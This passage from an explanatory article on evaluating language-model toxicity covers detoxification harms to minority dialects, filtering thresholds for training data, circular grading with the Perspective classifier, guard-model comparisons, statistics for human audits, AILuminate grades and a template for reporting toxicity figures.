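*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with GPT-2 and four methods: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, rejecting outputs, and GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to steer word choices. The measure was perplexity, which is exp(loss) and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model has for the next word. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority groups.

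Stronger steering widened the gap between the dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong GeDi steering. Crowd workers who compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of plain GPT-2 found less toxicity with every method, but the continuations of tweets in African-American English went off topic more often.

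Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Crowd workers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, so classifiers learn to treat it as a sign of toxicity, as they do with group names. The methods then steer the language model away from both the dialect and the names. Some of the damage may also come from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets, but that alone wouldn't explain why the damage was greater for one dialect than for the other.

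This kind of harm can also leave the loss almost unchanged. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a system that rejects outputs accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than −ln(ε)/n. If a system rejects each text about actresses with 99% probability, the loss per token on a 100-token text can rise by at most 0.046. That looks negligible, even though the system has almost stopped writing about actresses. To detect this, a team has to count how often its model mentions each group before and after detoxification.

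A score can also exaggerate differences between dialects. When the DeepMind researchers used tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after African-American English tweets and 0.14 after the other tweets. Human ratings showed no such gap (0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04). The difference in the automatic scores may therefore come largely from Perspective.

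### How strictly to filter training data

A developer who knows these costs still has to choose a threshold. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 after filtering it with Perspective at five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The last two columns show the change relative to the unfiltered model:

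| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
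| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Removing the most toxic 2% of the data did not change how often the model wrote flagged text. Stricter filters did, but they also made the model worse at recognizing toxicity, even after further training for that task. The steepest decline came between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. On texts that people had written to fool classifiers, the AUC fell from 0.842 without a filter to 0.756 at a threshold of 0.3. Strict filtering is therefore a risk for a company that plans to build a moderation tool from its language model.

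The decline in question answering is harder to explain. Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered models had less data, and the study didn't compare them with models that had the same amount of data removed at random. But the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and improved the results, so the amount of data isn't the only factor.

These thresholds don't carry over to other datasets. Longpre and colleagues kept 86% of C4 with a threshold of 0.7, while Welbl and colleagues kept 85% with a threshold of 0.2. Longpre's team used a version of C4 that still included documents containing listed swear words, so it had more high-scoring text, and Perspective may have changed between the two studies. On the Pile, a more varied collection, a threshold of 0.3 discarded 40% of the data but lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts only from 88.9% to 78.5%. Filtering with a list of forbidden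 words discarded less data and lowered the probability to 76.1%. Choosing a filter by the share and kind of text it removes makes more sense than choosing it by its threshold.

### Toxic training data that helps later

Filtering looks less attractive still if the developer plans to detoxify the finished model anyway. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, until these made up as much as 25% of the data. They then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations, and graded the outputs with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. The best results came with about 10% of 4chan posts:

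| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
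| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training with 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering but less toxic with it. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in directions it shares with unrelated concepts, so steering against toxicity disturbs those concepts too. They think that with more examples, the model represents toxicity separately from other concepts. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations identified toxic text slightly more accurately when the model had been trained with 4chan posts.

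Comparing models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because the same strength reduces the two models' quality by different amounts. At a similar loss, the advantage is large on ToxiGen and small on RealToxicityPrompts. For example, medium steering of the 4chan model gave 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the C4 model gave 13.3 at 2.88. The DPO results are more convincing, because training on data with 10% 4chan posts lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 29.7 to 13.0 and the loss barely changed (2.71 and 2.73).

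This result is a good reason not to assume that a stricter filter makes a safer product, though it comes from small models and one source of toxic text. A developer who publishes a model's weights should be more cautious about training on toxic text than one who runs the model as a service, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off the steering. Without steering, the model is more toxic than one trained on clean data.

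Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. A method called INST adds a sentence before each training text saying whether Perspective rated the text as toxic. Developers later prompt the model with the sentence used for non-toxic text. In tests by Li and colleagues, this cut toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 19.0 but hardly changed it on RealToxicityPrompts (31.2 and 30.1).

### Grading with the classifier that did the filtering

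Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the models. Their evidence for the benefits of filtering is therefore weaker than their evidence for its drawbacks, which they measured with question-answering tests and separate toxicity datasets. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, the model writes less of it, and Perspective gives the model a better grade. Any polite contempt that Perspective misses stays in the training data, and the model can reproduce it without getting a worse grade.

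Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also describe a loop in which researchers label a dataset with Perspective, train a model on those labels, and then evaluate the model with Perspective. The model scores well for repeating Perspective's mistakes. They conclude that a measuring tool has to be independent of whatever it evaluates.

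The usual remedy is a held-out classifier that developers use only for evaluation. They must also avoid using it for smaller decisions, such as when to stop training or which of ten versions to release, because choosing the version with the best held-out score makes that score a target too.

The simple model from above shows how much a held-out classifier helps. Suppose the developer selects a reply for which the first classifier's estimate is m. A second classifier has errors of the same size, and its errors have a correlation of ρ with those of the first. Its expected estimate is then

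(1 + ρ) × m/2

If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the second classifier gives the true gain, m/2, on average. If ρ is 0.5, it gives 0.75m, which overstates the true gain by half. If the two classifiers make identical errors, the second also gives m, so it can't detect the first one's overstatement.

Shared training labels raise ρ. Detoxify and Perspective are different programs, but both learned from ratings that Jigsaw collected, so both repeat those raters' misjudgements about dialect or identity terms. Detoxify can show whether a model exploits a quirk of Perspective's software, but it is a poor check on mistakes that both learned from the raters. The BERT classifier in DeepMind's experiment has the same limitation because the researchers trained it on Jigsaw's Civil Comments.

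Their human ratings allow a rough test of whether the classifier used as a target becomes less reliable than the other. This table gives each classifier's rank correlation with human ratings:

| Method | BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Training filter at 0.05, using Perspective | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Rejecting outputs, using BERT | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Filtering with Perspective reduced Perspective's agreement with people much more than BERT's, as expected. But when BERT was used to reject outputs, Perspective, rather than BERT, again got worse. With 300 texts per setup, these differences are uncertain and don't support a general rule that the held-out classifier is the better measure of toxicity.

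Wehner and Fritz used probes as a check instead. These are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations rather than its text, and some were kept out of the model's training. After DPO on pairs chosen with the text classifier, the held-out probes had an AUC of 0.866 and newly trained probes had 0.770. When the pairs were chosen with a single probe, the figures were 0.938 and 0.926. This suggests that training on a probe needn't destroy its usefulness, though the results come from a single noisy run. But the probes learned from the text classifier's labels, so they can't reveal toxicity that the classifier misses.

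A held-out judge is better if it was trained on different labels, and preferably with a different definition of harm. A team that trained against Detoxify could grade its model with a guard model that follows the team's own policy, after checking the guard model against human labels. If the share of replies flagged falls by 80% under Detoxify but by 30% under the guard model, the team has reason to read the replies on which the two disagree. In DeepMind's summary of its experiment, Welbl and colleagues recommend such an "ensemble of metrics", including checks for lost coverage of minority groups.

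### How papers from 2026 evaluate detoxification

Recent research hasn't solved the problem. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists the usual measures. For systems that rewrite toxic text, a common one is the share of outputs that a classifier labels non-toxic. Some researchers use classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data. The survey treats human judgement as the final standard.

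Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use Detoxify both to select training texts and to grade the trained model. Their method has a language model rewrite each toxic training text in several ways, then keeps the version that best combines a low Detoxify score with a meaning close to the original. Training GPT2-XL on these versions lowered its toxicity probability, as measured by Detoxify, from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best competing method reached 0.42.

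The paper's own tests show that picking versions by Detoxify score didn't cause the fall in toxicity probability, even though the method looks circular. With simple rewriting, the probability was 0.48 whether or not the researchers used Detoxify to pick versions. When they also suppressed words that a deliberately toxic model was more likely to use, it fell to 0.26 without Detoxify and 0.28 with it.

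These comparisons still measure toxicity only with Detoxify, and the outputs also became more repetitive. In the main result, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22. A model that writes 25 similar continuations has fewer chances to produce a high score, which lowers the toxicity probability even if the average continuation is no less toxic. Repetition can't explain most of the improvement, because suppressing toxic words lowered toxicity in the smaller tests without making the text much more repetitive, but it may explain some of the further drop to 0.18. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a systematic human evaluation of text quality.

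*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports the highest and average toxicity scores for each prompt, and the share of prompts with any completion above 0.5. Reporting both the average and the maximum makes it easier to spot an improvement that comes only from repetition, but all three toxicity figures depend on a classifier. The paper measures fluency with a larger language model from the same family as the one under test.

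*CausalDetox* (2026) adds a human evaluation in which two annotators independently rate 60 outputs for toxicity and fluency. The instructions include a garbled sentence as an example of the lowest fluency rating. Rating fluency this way guards against a model that gets low toxicity scores by writing nonsense. Sixty outputs are too few to establish that toxicity is rare, because even if the annotators found no toxic ones, the true rate could be about 5%.

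## Deciding what safety claim a score can support

A team with a flagged share of 2% still has to decide what to tell its customers or a regulator. It could make any of four claims, which this table puts in order of the evidence they need:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What most often defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| "This text deserves review" | Flagged texts are harmful much more often than random ones | Harm is so rare that reviewers read almost nothing but false flags |
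| "Version B scores lower than A" | The same classifier version, prompts and number of replies for both, and a difference larger than the margin of error | The classifier changed between the two measurements |
| "B is less toxic than A" | Human labels on replies from both versions | B's wording changed in ways that affect the classifier more than readers |
| "Harm is below a stated level" | Human labels on random texts, flagged and unflagged, from the setting in question | Harmful texts that the classifier didn't flag |

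Even a weak classifier can support the claim that a text deserves review. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe. Llama Guard 4, using its own categories, flagged 11.5% of the random posts, and only 9% of those it flagged were unsafe. That is about three times the rate among all the random posts, and moderators who read only the flagged posts would find 42% of the unsafe ones. Removing posts because of these flags alone would be unjustifiable. OpenAI likewise advises developers to treat the scores from its moderation endpoint as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

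Another way to choose texts for human review is to pick the ones the classifier is least sure about. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) simulated this on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. When people took over the less certain half, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Google's Gemma 2 and from 14% to 4% for the larger Qwen 2.5. It fell only from 32% to 25% for OLMo 2, an open model that was often wrong with high confidence.

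A claim about scores needs a margin of error. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 2,000 replies from version A and 40 of 2,000 from version B. Version B's flagged share is one percentage point lower, with a margin of error of almost one point either way. The team should also score both sets of replies on the same day.

Before claiming that B is less toxic, the team has to rule out that only the style changed. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. A chatbot that explains its refusals may therefore have a larger share of its responses flagged than one that just says no.

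Guard models can also flag a safe reply because the prompt is unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attached the same 250 safe replies first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose by 42 percentage points. The share didn't rise for ShieldGemma, which uses a separate template for judging replies.

A held-out classifier can catch some of these problems, but only human labels can confirm whether toxicity fell, and detecting a small drop requires many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of toxic replies from 1% to 0.5% in random samples, people would have to label about 4,700 replies from each version.

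The claim that harm is below some level depends mostly on texts that nobody flagged. Among the random posts, Bluesky's own moderation system flagged no safe ones but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. Anyone who relied on its flags would have estimated the unsafe share at about 0.3%, a ninth of what the researchers found.

### Designing the human audit

An audit has to cover the whole range of scores without spending all its labels on harmless text. The usual solution is to split the texts into bands by score, label a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the band. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a month and the threshold is 0.7:

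| Score | Replies | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 20,000 | 300 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 80,000 | 300 | 30 | 8,000 |
| Below 0.4 | 900,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 18,000 harmful replies, or 1.8%. Without weights, the team would report 180 of 900, or 20%, because high-scoring replies make up a far larger share of the labelled sample than of the traffic. The classifier flagged 10,000 of the estimated 18,000, so its true positive rate is 56%.

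One in ten replies in the middle band is harmful, so lowering the threshold to flag the whole band adds nine false flags for each harmful reply it catches. This makes sense only if missing a harmful reply is more than nine times as bad as a false flag.

If w is a band's share of all replies, p the harmful share of its sample and n the number labelled, the standard formulas are

estimate = Σ w × p

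margin of error = 1.96 × √(Σ w² × p(1 − p) / n)

For this audit, the estimate is 1.8%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin is too small because the lowest band adds nothing to it. The sample from that band contained no harmful replies, so p, the harmful share, is 0 and so is p(1 − p), as if the team knew that all 900,000 low-scoring replies were harmless.

### What zero in 300 means

If a fraction p of the texts are harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding none. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

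| Random unflagged texts, none harmful | Upper 95% limit | Harmful texts per million, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If a team reads 300 random unflagged texts and finds none harmful, the harmful share of unflagged texts could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 in a million. Finding one harmful text raises that limit to about 1.6%, and finding two raises it to 2.1%. These limits assume that the raters recognise every harmful text they read. If they miss a fifth of the harmful texts, finding none in 300 gives a limit of 1.25%.

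In the chatbot audit, the lowest band could hold up to 9,000 harmful replies that the sample missed, or 0.9% of all replies. The true positive rate could then be as low as 37%. Adding the 0.9% to the top of the standard margin gives a cautious upper limit of 3% for the share of replies that are harmful. The team can therefore claim that fewer than 3% of replies are harmful, but not that fewer than 2% are.

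More labels from the lowest band would narrow this range the most. If the team expects about 0.2% of that band to be harmful, the best split of 900 labels is roughly 490 from the lowest band, 290 from the middle and 120 from the top. Many teams instead read mainly what the classifier flagged.

Majumdar and colleagues picked the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts most similar to posts that Bluesky had moderated, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. A search like this is an efficient way to learn what kinds of harm a system misses, but it can't show how common those harms are, because it selects posts that resemble known violations.

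### When the raters disagree

Agreement between raters depends heavily on which texts they read. Two of the researchers independently labelled every Bluesky post and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81), but many of those posts were easy, such as updates from news organisations. When two researchers judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, kappa was only 0.27. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

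An audit should therefore report rater agreement separately for each score band, since a single figure can hide serious disagreement near the threshold. Reporting the harmful share under more than one rule for counting a reply as harmful also helps. If at least one of three raters objects to 200 of the 300 flagged replies, a majority to 150 and all three to 120, the harmful share of that band is 67%, 50% or 40%, depending on the rule. A company that publishes only the 40% figure should disclose that it chose a lenient definition of harm.

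Some guard models now offer a label for such cases. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Controversial" category for texts whose safety depends on context or policy. On Aegis, a dataset with a strict policy, counting these texts as unsafe matched the labels better than counting them as safe. The operator still has to decide how to count them, and that decision affects the share of texts flagged.

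### The verdict on Perspective

Researchers often made the stronger claims in the first table without this kind of audit. Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and got 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 229 that used or studied Perspective, and they found 12 more by tracing where datasets came from. One researcher classified all the papers by hand, mostly from passages that mention the tool:

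| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

140 of the 241 papers used Perspective as a measuring instrument or a filter. When a language model checked the classification, its answers matched the researcher's on whether to include a paper in 97% of cases, but on the type of use in only 80%. After reviewing the disagreements, the researcher changed three labels. The totals are probably sound, though the boundaries between the categories are a matter of judgement.

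Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective "was never fit for the central role it came to play". They base this on the problems described in earlier sections: a vague definition, scores without a stable meaning, unannounced updates, and the use of one tool both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. They blame researchers as well as Jigsaw, because the field kept using the tool after its problems were known.

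They then propose ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Every result names a fixed version of the model, the data and the metric |
| Validity | The documentation states what the tool measures and where it stops working |
| Context | The tool takes account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
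| Uncertainty | The score reflects how far people agree, rather than the model's confidence |
| Languages | The maintainers test each language and publish separate results |
| Independence | No company controls the tool, and it doesn't grade models trained on its own labels |
| Transparency | Outsiders can audit the model, its training data and the instructions to raters |
| Legitimacy | Affected communities help define toxicity, and their disagreements stay visible |
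| Accountability | Independent auditors test the tool continuously, and the maintainers publish the fixes |
| Sustainability | Several institutions fund it, so no single one can shut it down by leaving |

Some of these requirements conflict. A tool that considers the speaker and the conversation must collect more personal data, often about people who are already targets of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't estimate what such a tool would cost.

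The verdict is fair for the role it addresses, but it doesn't rule out every use of Perspective or similar tools. A forum whose moderators read every flagged comment can use scores that have no fixed meaning, as long as the flagged comments are worth reading. On tweets to British politicians, Perspective was good at ranking toxic tweets above harmless ones, even though its scores were far too high as probabilities. In DeepMind's detoxification experiment, average human ratings mostly fell as Perspective's scores fell, so the comparison between models held up when people checked it. The review also notes that Perspective beat academic hate speech models in realistic tests, though all of them did poorly.

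Hartmann and colleagues also concede that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their products, so Perspective's faults are unusually well documented. A closed tool with fewer known faults isn't necessarily better.

An archive of Perspective scores keeps some comparisons possible after the shutdown. It draws on 6.16 million records sent to the service between May and August 2026, and has scores on all six main attributes for 5.9 million of them. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. Because the service never revealed its version, each score is labeled with the time of the query instead. The archive contains record numbers and scores but no texts, so users have to download the original datasets and match the records to them. A team can then run its new classifier on RealToxicityPrompts, for example, and see where its scores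 differ from Perspective's. But the team can't recover the scores that older versions of Perspective gave, which many published results rely on.

### The replacements

None of the likely replacements removes the need for human labels. The last row of this table gives the strongest claim that each can support without them:

| | Detoxify | OpenAI's endpoint | Guard model with a written policy | AILuminate |
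|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines harm | Jigsaw, through its raters | OpenAI, in thirteen categories | Whoever writes the policy | MLCommons, in a published standard |
| Can a user fix the version? | Yes, by keeping the files | Only by requesting a dated model | Yes, if the prompt is saved too | Yes, by naming the benchmark release |
| Main weakness | Reacts to profanity and identity terms | Categories may not match the user's harm | Results change with the wording of the policy | Covers only its own prompts and languages |
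| Strongest claim alone | "B scores lower than A" | "B scores lower than A" | "B scores lower than A" under this policy | "B gets a better grade than A" on this benchmark |

Detoxify is the natural choice for continuing work that began with Perspective, but it uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its developers warn of bias against vulnerable minorities. It needs little enough compute for a first pass over a large dataset, but is a poor choice for a team worried about politely worded contempt.

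OpenAI's endpoint scores what a text contains, which isn't always harmful. Its "violence" category covers any depiction of death or injury, and in OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8. A history website would get many violence flags. Users can request a dated version, but nobody outside the company can inspect the model.

Guard models have more recent test results than the other tools. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen on public datasets. Five of them illustrate the range, with all figures in percent:

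| Guard model | Ranking (AUPRC) | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Calibration error | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8 | 80.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9 | 77.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 93.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8 | 35.7 | 16.1 | 98.0 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The last column comes from a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them.

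LLaDA-Guard, built by Lek and colleagues, leads WildGuard in F1 by too little to matter. A more instructive result is that the smallest ShieldGemma ranked texts well on one dataset, with an AUPRC of 90.9, but had an F1 of only 26.2 at a threshold of 0.5. If about half of those texts were harmful and it flagged few harmless ones, it caught only about 15% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would probably have raised its F1 substantially, so a buyer who picks a guard model by its published F1 may reject a good one.

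Poor calibration is also easier to fix than missed harm. Hu found that six general-purpose language models were all overconfident as moderators. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each model's verdicts by a single fitted number, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict. The four guard models Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses were texts it was not meant to catch.

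All these test sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 91.3% on one test for a small guard model that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question. On the random Bluesky posts, the model's F1 was 13%. It caught 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged 34% of all posts. With the same error rates on a half-harmful set, its F1 would have been about 84%, so most of the gap comes from the base rate.

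### Whoever writes the policy sets the threshold

A written policy lets a team define the harm it cares about, which Perspective never allowed. It also gives whoever writes the policy considerable control over the results. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models Bluesky's rules in varying detail. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions to the bare definitions roughly halved the share of random posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, without any change to a numerical threshold.

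The same researchers found that 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same when the instructions became more or less detailed. Because harm is rare, even a few changed verdicts can greatly alter the share of posts flagged. For example, a model could flag 8% of posts under a short policy and half as many under a long one, while up to 96% of its verdicts stayed the same.

This creates a new way to game a safety figure. A developer can lower the rate by adding an exception for "satire" or "heated debate" to the policy, without changing the chatbot or the guard model. Some exceptions are justified, and the detailed Bluesky rules brought the models closer to human judgement. The safeguard is to settle the policy before anyone sees the results, publish it in full, and have the raters use the same text.

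Small changes in the prompt can also affect whether a model flags too much or too little. Hu reworded the instructions for four models without changing their meaning, and the models kept their original tendency in 11 of 12 tests. But when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the tendency reversed in four of the 12. All four reversals came from two of the models. A team can test its own model for this in an afternoon.

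Following several policies at once is still hard for models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that reason from a policy supplied by the user. When applying several policies together, the larger one got every label right on only 46.3% of texts, slightly better than GPT-5 at 43.2%. This standard is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right on only about 47% of texts if its errors were independent.

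OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-reading models. It also describes using small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower internal model should assess. Toxicity scores are best suited to this kind of quick triage, but the better model never assesses text that the fast classifier does not flag.

### What an AILuminate grade means

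Unlike the other tools, AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a whole system. MLCommons sends the system a set of prompts and uses a group of evaluator models to identify replies that violate its standard. The share of replies in violation determines the grade, from Poor to Excellent. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* presents MLCommons as a model of governance because it is a non-profit with members from companies, universities and civil society.

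According to *AILuminate* (2025), the evaluators' designers tried above all to keep them from passing replies that violate the standard. This makes sense when most replies are safe and a miss is serious, but reducing misses usually increases false flags. The violation rate is then the share of replies the evaluators flag, and it needs the same audit as any other flagged share. MLCommons itself warns that using automatic evaluation for subjective criteria introduces noise.

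The grades are also relative to the best widely available systems, so "Very Good" doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm, and a system could get a lower grade in a later release because its competitors had improved. Relative grades are useful to a buyer comparing products, but a regulator who wants to know how many users will see harmful replies needs the underlying counts and a sample of real traffic.

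A good grade under normal use also doesn't show that a model is safe with users who try to break it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but all the models tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark in draft. Full results for ordinary prompts exist only in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development.

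The developers of AILuminate have been open about such gaps. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of a list of problems they found in their first version that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 people worked on fixing these problems for the next version and found many more problems in the process.

### A reporting template

Anyone who publishes a toxicity figure can give readers what they need to judge it in about half a page. The example entries use the chatbot audit from above:

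| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 3% of English replies in October were harmful under the attached definition |
| Attribute or policy | Harassment policy, full text attached, fixed before scoring |
| Classifier | Name, dated version, exact prompt and settings |
| Date of scoring | 3 November, all replies on the same day |
| Threshold and reason | 0.7, which flags about 1% of harmless control texts |
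| Flagged share at several thresholds | 10% at 0.4, 2% at 0.7, 0.5% at 0.9 |
| Human audit | 900 replies from three score bands, three raters each, with agreement given for each band |
| Harmful share | 1.8% by majority vote, with a cautious upper limit of 3% |
| Audited error rates | Precision 50%, false positive rate 1%, true positive rate 56% and possibly as low as 37% |
| Was the system optimised against the score? | No, but its training filter used a classifier that learned from the same raters |
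| Not covered | Jailbreak prompts, other languages, images |

If the publisher leaves the human audit entries blank, it can still claim that one version scores lower than another, but not that it is less toxic. If the publisher answers yes to the question about optimisation, or doesn't answer it, readers should also ask for human labels on unflagged replies from before and after the change.
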